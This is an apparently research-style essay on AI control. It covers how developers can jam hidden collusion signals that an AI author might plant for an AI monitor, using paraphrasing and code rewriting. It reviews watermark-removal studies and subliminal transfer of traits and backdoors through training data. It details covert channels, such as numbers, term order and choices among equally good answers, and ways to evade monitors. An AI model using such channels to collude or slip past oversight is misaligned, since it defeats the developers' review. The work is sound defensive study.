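Ordinary wording is mostly easy to paraphrase. "We trained 24 networks" could become "The experiment used 24 networks" without losing anything. But the order of sentences can matter. If the paraphraser moved the mention of the two excluded runs to the start, it would suggest that the researchers dropped them before comparing the groups. If they actually dropped them after seeing the results, the paraphrase would hide a reason to trust the $p$-value less.

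Technical terms can look like ordinary words, so a paraphraser may replace them with synonyms that change the meaning. It might change "froze" to "disabled", but a frozen layer still takes part in the calculation, unlike a disabled one. It might change "significantly" to "considerably", which turns a claim about statistical evidence into a claim about size. "Diverged" could become "failed", which would also cover a run that stopped because of a power cut.

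"Settled loss" is a special case because the imaginary researchers invented the term, so their choice of name could carry part of a signal. "Final loss" would be a natural paraphrase, but it already means something different. It is safer to have ordinary software replace the invented name with a neutral label, such as "quantity A", throughout the manuscript, tables and code. The software doesn't need to understand the idea, but somebody has to tell it which terms are new. If it relabelled an established term by mistake, the monitor would find it harder to compare the work with earlier research.

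In the last row, only the form can change, and only slightly. Software could write 0.00037 as $3.7\times10^{-4}$, or consistently use different letters in the equation. The citation has to stay because it is a factual claim about whose method the researchers followed, and citing a similar paper instead would make that claim false.

Software can also protect these parts from careless paraphrasing. It replaces each number, equation and citation with a placeholder, has the model paraphrase the rest, and puts the originals back. If a placeholder is missing or appears twice, the software rejects the paraphrase. This would have preserved the figure of $11,457, but annual expenses could still have become monthly ones unless the placeholder also covered the unit.

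Even a perfect paraphraser that rewords every sentence in a paper can leave a signal in the numbers if it has to keep them unchanged. The researchers chose four of the settings themselves: 0.00037, 1,200, 0.3 and 500. If every value with the same number of significant digits were equally likely, these four could hold about 19 bits, nearly twice what a ten-bit mark needs. The real figure is lower because honest authors prefer round numbers, but these settings come from only one paragraph.

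### Choosing the paraphraser

A weak trusted model is the obvious choice of paraphraser, since it has no reason to preserve a signal and would probably not recognise one. But it is likely to distort the newest research most. While it can draw on many phrasings of a familiar idea, it may replace an unfamiliar idea with the nearest familiar one, as with "settled loss" and "final loss". The monitor would then review a more conventional paper than the one the author wrote.

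Small models can also be unreliable at paraphrasing. In the discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger says he switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet after finding it very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to paraphrase long texts.

A stronger model would understand the new idea better, but the developer may have no more reason to trust it than to trust the author. It could recognise a signal and preserve it, or add one of its own. A reader of Roger's post similarly suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same hidden code as its successor and kept it intact. Roger replied that he would be very surprised if it could, though he wanted to see the test repeated with other paraphrasers.

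His reply is convincing for encoded reasoning, because an older model has had no chance to learn a code that a newer one developed in its own training. It is less convincing for collusion signals. These are far simpler than a code for doing mathematics, and related models might settle on the same ones without prior agreement. A model from another company is a safer choice, but it may still recognise some signals.

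A developer could combine the two by having a trusted model write the paraphrase and a stronger one check it for errors. The stronger model could then use its objections to pass hidden information. If it can request new versions until it has seen about 1,000, it can choose one that carries a ten-bit signal. The developer should therefore allow only a few attempts and send any objections to a person, who can decide whether the meaning has changed.

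The person could also settle the technical terms directly, without relying on either model's understanding. At three minutes a paragraph, a 50-paragraph paper would take two and a half hours. The person would need to know the field well and would end up reading the whole paper closely, which is the work the developer had hoped to hand to the monitor.

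## Rewriting watermarked text and code

Most of what researchers know about how hidden signals survive rewriting comes from attempts to remove watermarks. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that a detector can recognise the output as machine-made. Plagiarists want to remove watermarks, and researchers have measured in some detail how much rewriting this takes, first in prose and then in code.

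### A pattern spread over many words

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to watermark the output. At each step, the watermarking software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into new "green" and "red" lists. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the model draws one.

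A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and compare the count with what chance would produce. If the detector scores $m$ tokens, a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, and $K$ of the scored tokens turn out to be green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{K-m\gamma}{\sqrt{m\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose the detector scores 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. An unmarked passage would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A passage with 90 green tokens has a $z$ of 6.5. Chance alone produces a $z$ above 4 only about three times in 100,000.

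The method works only where the model has more than one likely next word. A boost of 2, a middling setting in these tests, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. But if the model gives a red word a probability of 99.9 per cent, the same boost raises the chance of any other word being picked from 0.1 to only 0.7 per cent, even if every alternative is green.

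### The remover's position

The developer puts a watermark into everything a model writes, and it shows only where the text came from. An author model would put a collusion signal only into selected artifacts, to get them approved, and would hide the signal from the developer.

Watermarks and collusion signals also differ in form. A watermark is a slight statistical bias across hundreds of tokens, which a program can detect only by counting. A collusion signal could be a single odd number or name, and a capable model reading it might still recognise it after a clumsy rewrite.

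Papers on watermarks call anyone who tries to remove one "the attacker". A developer jamming collusion signals has the same goal as this attacker, which is to erase a hidden signal without knowing how it is encoded and without spoiling the work. The easier watermarks are to remove, the more hopeful the developer can be that jamming will work.

But the attacker has an easier job than the developer. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, point out that someone cheating with a watermarked essay can replace it with any other essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase. A developer who showed the monitor a different paper of the same quality would learn nothing about the original.

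### A random walk among good answers

Zhang and colleagues used the attacker's freedom to prove a general result. Given a quality check and a way to make small random changes, an attacker can erase any watermark without making the output worse. The attack has three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the watermarked output, for instance by deleting a few words and having a weak model fill the gap.
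2. Run the quality check. If the new version is at least as good as the original output, keep it. Otherwise, go back to the previous version.
3. Repeat many times.

The attacker takes a random walk through the set of good outputs. The proof requires a quality check that is reliable up to the standard of the model's own outputs. Random changes must also preserve quality reasonably often, but not always, because the check rejects the failures. Finally, the walk must be able to reach any good output from any other without passing through a bad one, and it must not be locked into a regular cycle.

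Under these conditions, the result of a long enough walk hardly depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. After that many steps, the final version is close to a random draw from the good outputs. The probability of each output depends on how the attacker makes changes, not on the secret key.

A usable detector must rarely flag text that the watermarked model didn't write, or teachers would keep accusing honest students. Suppose it flags a share $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ of such text, and the walk is within a distance $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ of complete mixing. The detector then misses the final version with probability at least about

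$$(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\epsilon_{\text{dist}}).$$

If both are 1 per cent, that is 98 per cent. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about half that, because it assumes a well-connected walk only for outputs of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to lower-quality outputs recovers most of the difference.

Complete mixing would be ideal for a developer. A mark would then appear about as often in work that began without it as in work that began with it, so the monitor would learn almost nothing from seeing it. This would be true whether the author and the monitor had shared a key or had merely guessed the same signal, and the developer wouldn't need to know what the signal was.

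Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news articles of about 200 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. A weaker model filled the gaps, and two other models checked the quality. The average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for one watermarking scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for another and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, rated the rewritten articles only slightly worse than the originals.

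The quality check seems to have mattered a great deal, because the small gap-filling model could supply variety but couldn't have maintained quality alone. When it wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time.

The theorem does not apply where only one good answer exists, but a watermark cannot be embedded there either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of linear equations with one solution, which the model must write in a prescribed format. They also describe a thought experiment in which the user deliberately creates this situation by adding an arbitrary numerical condition to the request, chosen so that only one of the many good answers is likely to meet it. The model would then have no choice of answers in which to hide a signal, just as a signer has none when each message has only one valid signature.

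A condition that permitted only one version of a program would suit a developer very well, but the author would have to find that version. A program with 200 bits of free choices has $2^{200}$ versions. Removing even ten of those bits would require the author to try about 1,000 versions, and 190 bits would remain.

### How far the walk gets in practice

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found that they held up poorly. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, write 270 texts with three kinds of watermark, then attacked the texts with seven kinds of edit, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document.

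The researchers could not calculate the mixing time directly, so they tested whether the random walks still depended on their starting points. They took two different answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model at intervals which answer the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 answered 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini-high answered the rest correctly.

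An attacker needs to remove the watermark but can leave other traces of the original. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one scheme's watermark from 75 per cent of the texts, although judges could still tell where the texts had come from.

Two answers to one prompt can differ in their plot, argument or choice of facts, and enough of that difference survived every kind of editing to identify the source. This result is more worrying for a developer, because an author could probably send one bit that survives editing by choosing which of two equally good things to say.

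Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can always turn one good output into another. In their example, a story like *Star Wars* would have to pass through muddled mixtures of the two to become one like *The Lord of the Rings*. Proofs have the same problem, because a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may both be sound, but a version halfway between them is usually nonsense. A strict quality check would reject the halfway versions, so the author's choice between the two methods would survive any number of small edits.

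Automatic quality checks were also less reliable than the theorem requires. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human judgements of 795 edited texts and tested how well various models matched them. The best, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77.4 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It was too expensive to run at every step, so the attacks used a cheaper model. People agreed that quality had survived in only about 66 per cent of the edited texts that the cheaper model passed.

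The attacks removed the watermark from 26.1 per cent of texts on average. Volunteers compared 289 of the successful rewrites with the originals and judged 172 of the rewrites worse. Counting only the rewrites that people found at least as good as the original reduced the average success rate to 10.5 per cent, and no combination of edit and watermark exceeded 49 per cent.

The 10.5 per cent may be too low. A volunteer who feels obliged to choose between two equally good texts will pick the original half the time, and the study counts each of those choices as damage. But chance can't explain all of the damage counted. For one watermark, the volunteers approved 13 of 20 texts after sentence-by-sentence rewriting and only 1 of 20 after single-word replacements.

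Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better models would probably help the attacker. They used models from 2025 or earlier and had few volunteers. More computing time would also help. One of their document-rewriting methods took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps. A student with a deadline might not wait that long, but a laboratory reviewing an important result easily could.

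### Changing code without changing what it does

Code looks like a better candidate for rewriting. A program's wording can change almost completely while its behaviour stays the same, and ordinary software can make many of these changes by following fixed rules.

An early test used very simple edits. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, watermarked Python functions written by two small Meta models, Llama-7B and CodeLlama-7B. A typical function had only about 100 tokens, and the detector recognised fewer than 30 per cent of them. It did better when the researchers gave it three functions at a time. They then applied each kind of edit five times and ran the detector again. These are the results for Llama-7B:

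| Edit | Detected, first scheme | Detected, second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Rename a variable | 57% | 20% |
| Insert a print statement | 58% | 32% |
| Insert code that has no effect | 38% | 1% |
| Wrap a statement in an error handler | 22% | 11% |

The second scheme's designers had meant it to withstand editing.

*Disappearing Ink* reports a stronger attack that uses ready-made tools. Programmers use obfuscators to make code hard to read, or minifiers to make it shorter, without changing what it does. The researchers ran four such tools on watermarked Python and JavaScript code from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. They tested three watermarking schemes, including Google's SynthID, at many settings.

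They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen watermarked program a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Before the attack, all three schemes could exceed 0.9 on Llama's code while keeping most of the programs correct. Afterwards, the AUROCs clustered around 0.5, and only 9 of 1,280 fell outside 0.4 to 0.6. A 2026 revision of the paper reports the same drop on larger programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects.

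The design of these watermarks helps explain the collapse. In most of the tests, each token's colour depended on that token and the four before it, so the detector could recover the original colour only if all five were intact. A rewrite that changes one token in ten at random, much less than obfuscators change, leaves about $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, of these groups intact. In the earlier example with 200 scored tokens, this would reduce $z$ from 6.5 to about 3.9.

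So the result probably reflects the fragility of these watermarks more than the thoroughness of the tools. PyMinifier, one of the weaker tools, brought 97.5 per cent of its results into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. In a published example, it mostly removed spaces and left all the variable names unchanged, so a collusion signal in a variable name would have survived.

Stronger obfuscation would remove the names too, but it would make the code too hard to review. One of the JavaScript tools turned a few readable lines into a long block of scrambled strings. The researchers judged quality by whether a program still passed its tests, which they acknowledge leaves out readability. Readability may not matter to a plagiarist, but a monitor has to understand the code to find its flaws.

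*Disappearing Ink* also adapts the random-walk theorem to code. Its version of the walk uses only reversible changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding or deleting a comment. These changes divide correct programs into separate families, and a walk can reach every program in its own family but none in another.

The proof therefore needs the extra assumption that watermark scores have the same distribution within each family as across all correct programs. To test this, the researchers took 1,620 strongly watermarked programs and ran 30 random walks from each. A statistical test found a significant departure from the expected scores in 3.9 per cent of the families. If the assumption were exactly true, about 5 per cent would show such a departure by chance.

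The researchers also explain that the assumption would fail if a watermark were in the structure of a program and the rules changed only the names. Every program in the family would then carry the same mark, and applying the rules repeatedly wouldn't remove it. A collusion signal would also survive rewriting if it were in the choice of algorithm, the data an experiment leaves out or a threshold that the rewriting tool doesn't change.

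### Marks that partly survived

*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that depends less on exact wording. It stores four bits in each function. Each bit determines whether GPT-4o makes a certain kind of behaviour-preserving change, such as to names, loops, arithmetic or layout. To read the mark, the system finds the original function in a stored collection, and GPT-4o identifies which changes were made.

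Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the watermarked functions to try to remove the mark. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of the bits right.

| Language | Bits read correctly before rewriting | Bits read correctly after rewriting | Rewritten programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 99.7% | 76.9% | 99.2% |
| JavaScript | 99.5% | 79.0% | 99.9% |
| C++ | 99.6% | 83.5% | 99.7% |
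| Python | 97.9% | 79.7% | 99.4% |

The same treatment reduced two competing watermarks to between 49 and 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

If the system reads each bit correctly 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it recovers all four bits about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by guessing. By the capacity formula for partial jamming, each choice can reliably carry at most about 0.28 bits. A ten-bit mark would need at least 36 choices, or nine functions with four choices each, and many research programs have more than nine functions.

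A colluding monitor would normally lack the unmarked original that CLASP relies on. Without it, the monitor can't tell whether a loop in the code was changed from another kind. The developer can prevent such comparisons by withholding earlier drafts and version histories from the monitor, but drafts also help an honest reviewer understand how the work developed.

GPT-4o also knew only in general terms that another model had added a mark, not where the mark was, and it rewrote each function only once. A developer could rewrite the code several times or use a tool that deliberately varies loops and arithmetic. Nearly all of the rewritten programs still passed their tests, which left room for heavier rewriting.

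### What the tests were doing

Almost all of these experiments used short programming exercises that come with tests specifying what the function should return for certain inputs. A computer can run these tests in a fraction of a second to check whether a rewrite has broken anything. The random walk needs this kind of quality check at every step.

Without the tests, a lot of damage would have gone unnoticed. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the code and also applied random edits meant to preserve what the program did. In Java, where the damage was worst, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 99.3 to 82.3 per cent after up to three edits, a loss of roughly 6 per cent per edit. At that rate, fewer than a third of the programs would still work after 20 edits, and a long random walk takes many more than 20.

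Even mature tools make mistakes. PyMinifier broke 0.21 per cent of the programs in the *Disappearing Ink* tests. In the failures the researchers examined, it had replaced one-element tuples with the element itself. They found the bug when some programs that had passed their tests began to fail them.

Whether an edit preserves a program's behaviour also depends on what the program is for. Suresh and colleagues count an added print statement as harmless, which it usually is unless another program reads the output. Their example of code that has no effect draws a random number and then ignores it. This makes no difference in a programming exercise, but in a training script that uses the same random number generator, it would change every later draw and therefore the results.

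Some CLASP rules also look safe but can change what a program does. One replaces $a/b$ with $a\times(1/b)$, which is equal in algebra but not always in double-precision arithmetic. There, 49 divided by 49 is exactly 1, but 49 times the computed value of 1/49 is 0.9999999999999999. A program that checks whether the result equals 1 would behave differently after this rewrite.

New research code often has no tests for its main result, because the experiment is run to find out what that result is. A laboratory can test parts of the code, such as data loading or a function that computes an average, but it can't specify in advance the accuracy a new training method should reach.

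The developer can check a rewrite by running it and the original program on the same input and comparing the outputs, even without knowing the correct answer. This works well for small, deterministic programs. It isn't practical if the original doesn't run, as is common with published research code, or if a single run takes weeks. The two versions could also still differ on inputs that the developer didn't try.

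The random walk also accepts versions that are better than the original, so it might accidentally repair a hidden flaw that the tests don't cover, just as a paraphraser might remove an author's mistake. The monitor would then approve the repaired program while the laboratory kept using the sabotaged one.

For routine code, the remedy is to use the version that the monitor approved. Research code, however, has usually produced its results before anyone reviews it. If the laboratory adopts the rewritten program, it has to run the experiment again, because the numbers in the manuscript came from the original program.

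### Reordering one sum

A harmless-looking rewrite can become a research question. For example, a training script adds five terms to get the total loss that the network should minimise. One term measures prediction errors, and the other four penalise different kinds of unwanted behaviour. The author could have written the terms in any of 120 orders, so their order could hide 6.9 bits of information. The developer therefore wants to sort them alphabetically, which would erase any message in the order.

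The CLASP rules treat regrouping a sum as a change that preserves behaviour, but rounding makes the total depend on the order of the additions, as it did for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, a different order may change the total by around 6 parts in 100 million.

A rounding difference can also become large within a single sum. Suppose the script later averages 20 million measurements, each exactly 1, by adding them one at a time in single precision. The running total stops growing at 16,777,216 because the next number this format can represent is 16,777,218, and each further addition of 1 rounds back down. The script outputs an average of 0.84. If the developer regroups the sum into batches of 1,000, the script outputs the correct average of 1, and the rewrite hides a serious error from the monitor.

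The five-term loss is harder to judge, because training feeds the result of each step into the next. If the initial difference of 6 parts in 100 million grew by 1 per cent per step (an invented rate), it would reach 1 per cent after about 1,200 steps, and the two versions would be training noticeably different networks.

The developer runs both versions to the end. The original reaches 73.4 per cent accuracy and the sorted version 73.1. The gap could come from rounding, or the sorting tool could have dropped a small penalty by mistake. If accuracy normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, one run of each version isn't enough to tell. The developer would need eight runs of each for a true accuracy loss of 0.3 points to be two standard errors from zero. At ten hours a run, checking this one line of code would take 160 hours of computing.

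A quicker check is to compare the two versions after one training step, before the difference has had time to grow. If only the rounding has changed, the totals should normally agree to about six digits. A missing penalty would usually show up immediately. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer to run this check, and it is probably good enough for most training scripts.

Close agreement between the original and rewritten code is not enough when the finding itself depends on rounding. In a study of why training at low precision sometimes becomes unstable, for example, the order of the additions might decide whether a run succeeds or diverges. The two versions could agree to six digits after one step, and one could still succeed while the other diverges. The developer would have to work out whether the order was an accident, a hidden signal or the discovery, as with the step size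 of 0.00037.

If the developer leaves such sums alone and jams everything else, two sums of five terms can still hold nearly 14 bits between them, enough for the ten-bit mark.

It would be better to require a summation routine that keeps the exact total and rounds only once, at the end. Every order then gives the same result, so the developer can sort the terms freely. Such routines are slower and help only with sums. The author would also have to use one from the beginning, because switching after the experiment could change the results just as reordering does.

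## Hidden traits in training data

A developer can rewrite even less of a dataset than of a program, because a table of 10,000 rows of numbers has no sentences to paraphrase or variable names to change. If an AI author could choose the numbers freely, a single three-digit number would hold about ten bits, enough for the ten-bit mark described earlier. The developer can't change the numbers if they are measurements, like the instrument readings in the earlier table.

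Developers also use models to write datasets for training other models. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such data can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even if nothing in the data refers to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*.

### Owls in the numbers

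The basic experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and largely repeat, has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, telling it that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
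3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune (train further) a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers. This copy is the student, and it never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. When the researchers trained a teacher to misbehave broadly, students trained on its number sequences became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

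Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed between 23 and 38 per cent of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. A person checking those examples would have found only numbers.

The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of the risks of training on AI-written data. Later work has found exceptions, but a shared base model still makes a large difference.

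### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains much of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and further training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. For any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. In a simplified version that measures the student's error by its square, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

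$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. Imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards all of the teacher's changes, including those that gave the teacher its preference for owls.

If the student starts with different weights, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to owls, so there is no particular reason to expect the step to point along $\delta$.

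The theorem covers one small step, and the overlap could be too slight to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher given only a system prompt about owls has the same weights as the student. Most of the later experiments use such teachers, so their results need a further explanation.

### A dispute about the cause

The first explanations of subliminal learning concerned individual tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers and animals are entangled inside a model, so making a certain number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues then found that students still acquired the trait from data without the entangled tokens. They traced the signal to a small share of positions where teachers with different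 preferences would write different next tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt about an animal acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the data, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Removing the student's own vector after training eliminated more than half of its new preference. Preferences for animals for which the vector had no effect, such as raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer.

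This account also fits the failure of transfer between different models, because each model represents owls by a different internal direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Hadley and Gultepe (2026), adds evidence that something specific to the weights carries the trait. They added random noise to the weights of teacher and student, and transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama.

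Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a simplified correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and they conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only under low-rank training, but they treat this as part of the mechanism.

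The disagreement is partly about words, since an effect can be real and still depend on a particular training method. A laboratory that wanted a specialised monitor at low cost might well use LoRA. It is also unclear how far the LoRA finding applies to the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The second finding by Nief and colleagues is more awkward for anyone trying to detect a hidden trait. They trained students of a wolf-loving teacher under one system prompt and tested them under others. These are the shares of answers that mentioned wolves at rank 32, against 8.9 per cent for the untrained model:

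| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| A ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The preference was strong only when the two prompts matched. In the last column, the two mismatched students had nearly the same rate, so about 19 per cent may be this model's usual rate under a ChatGPT prompt.

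### Silent traits

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait has gone when it measures zero under a new prompt, a result that a developer might take as proof that it has. They also measured how long a trait lasts when each student becomes the next teacher.

Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B were fine-tuned on text that gave the owl as the answer to questions about animals, until every test answer mentioned owls. Each copy then wrote number sequences used to train a fresh copy of the base model, which wrote the sequences for the next, and this continued for ten generations. Owls appeared in 55.6 per cent of answers after the first generation and 21.1 per cent after the tenth, an average relative drop of about a tenth per generation.

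With the system prompt removed, the three tenth-generation students never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but their internal activity still leaned in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. Vo and colleagues measured how each student's activity differed from the base model's, then added that difference to the base model. The base model, also without a system prompt, then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers. The students therefore still had the trait, and removing the system prompt had only kept it from showing.

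These lineages were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three because most of their teachers' answers passed the number filter. Among eight teachers trained by the same recipe, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. One lineage died out because its teacher mostly wrote text, leaving the first student very little to learn from.

A developer who trains a monitor on another model's data should therefore test it under the exact system prompt it will have in deployment, and also under the training prompt if it differs. A clean result under some other prompt is weak evidence that the monitor has no hidden traits.

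### What the defences achieve

Filtering is the least effective defence against hidden traits, because it removes only what a reader can see. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) had a Qwen teacher model with a favourite animal write mathematical solutions and chat answers. They removed every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, or that an AI judge flagged, then trained a Llama student model on the rest. The student still named the animal 34 per cent of the time.

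Paraphrasing is more effective, but it can also remove useful content. Prasanna and colleagues had the Llama model paraphrase the data before the student trained on it. Rewording only the questions reduced the preference moderately without losing any of the mathematics. Rewording the answers removed much more of the preference, but also some of the mathematics the student was supposed to learn. Llama tended to shorten long solutions, which made this loss worse.

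The paraphraser must not have the trait itself. Gisler and colleagues asked a dolphin-loving teacher to paraphrase ordinary sentences faithfully, and kept only versions that another model judged to have the same meaning. Students trained on these paraphrases showed a preference for dolphins 19 points higher than students of a neutral paraphraser did. The gap was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect for owls was not statistically significant.

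In tests by Prasanna and colleagues, the best defence was simply to train the student 16 times on 1,000 examples instead of once on 16,000. The preference fell to 2 per cent with no loss in mathematics performance. The researchers suspect that the student memorised particular wordings and so learned less of the faint pattern across examples, but they are unsure whether the defence would work for more complex traits. Their explanation is plausible because, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples.

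Other defences change the training process, and most need a description of the trait. In inoculation prompting, the developer includes an instruction during training telling the student that it loves owls, so that the preference comes to depend on the instruction. The developer then removes the instruction. Prasanna and colleagues found that the prompt had to identify the right animal, and that a general prompt about loving animals did little. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how far the student is moving towards a specified trait and penalise the movement. This worked well on Qwen, but in the animal tests it lowered Llama's accuracy at continuing number sequences by about 4 points.

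Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method called STIFLE for traits nobody has identified. They use one teacher model to write datasets for several tasks, then fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the resulting changes in its weights. A trait of the teacher should appear in every update to about the same degree, while skills should vary from task to task. STIFLE therefore scores each direction of weight change by dividing its average by its variance. A direction with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 would score 1.25, while one with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100 and be the better candidate for a hidden trait.

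The developer can then exaggerate the suspicious direction to see what it does. In one test, the altered model mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

| Defence | Result | Must the developer know the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by keyword and AI judge | 34% preference remains | Yes |
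| Filtering, then paraphrasing the questions | 22%; maths accuracy 78% (77% without paraphrasing) | No |
| Filtering, then paraphrasing answers in chunks | 11%; maths accuracy 73% | No |
| Filtering, then paraphrasing whole answers | 5%; maths accuracy 53% | No |
| Filtering, then repeating 1,000 examples 16 times | 2%; maths accuracy preserved | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Works if the prompt names the trait closely | Yes |
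| Penalising movement towards a trait | Malicious answers fall from 29.55% to 6.45% on Qwen | Yes |
| STIFLE | Suppresses animal preferences | No |

Many of the more precise earlier defences require knowing the trait, but paraphrasing does not, so Egan and colleagues overstate this by saying that all of them do. Their evidence comes from one small model and from animal preferences that the teacher had in every task. STIFLE returns a direction whether or not a hidden trait exists, so somebody has to interpret the result.

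Knowing roughly what to look for may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested groups of 30 related traits, such as colours. In 75.3 per cent of cases, another trait in the group increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

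### From a dataset to a monitor

Subliminal learning is a poor model of a collusion signal in two respects. First, it works by changing the student's weights, so a monitor that only reads a dataset is not exposed to it. A colluding author would have to influence the monitor through a single artifact, without thousands of training examples. Second, subliminal learning is unintended, since the teacher doesn't generate its numbers to send a message and the student doesn't search them for one.

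The comparison becomes much closer if a developer trains the next monitor on an AI author's work. Good examples of research review are scarce, and a strong model can write thousands cheaply. If that model is misaligned, the monitor might inherit the misalignment from reviews that all look sound. The author and the monitor would then share aims without having communicated. Prasanna and colleagues warn that a trusted model that has inherited misalignment unnoticed is particularly dangerous as a monitor, because the developer no longer suspects it.

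A model that inherited a tendency to approve everything would fail on honeypots, so the greater danger is that it inherits a tendency to approve only marked work. There is less evidence on such conditional traits. Prasanna and colleagues cite work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues in which backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, passed between model families despite filtering and paraphrasing. Egan and colleagues did not test STIFLE on backdoors, which might not affect every dataset in the consistent way the method requires because they appear only on a trigger.

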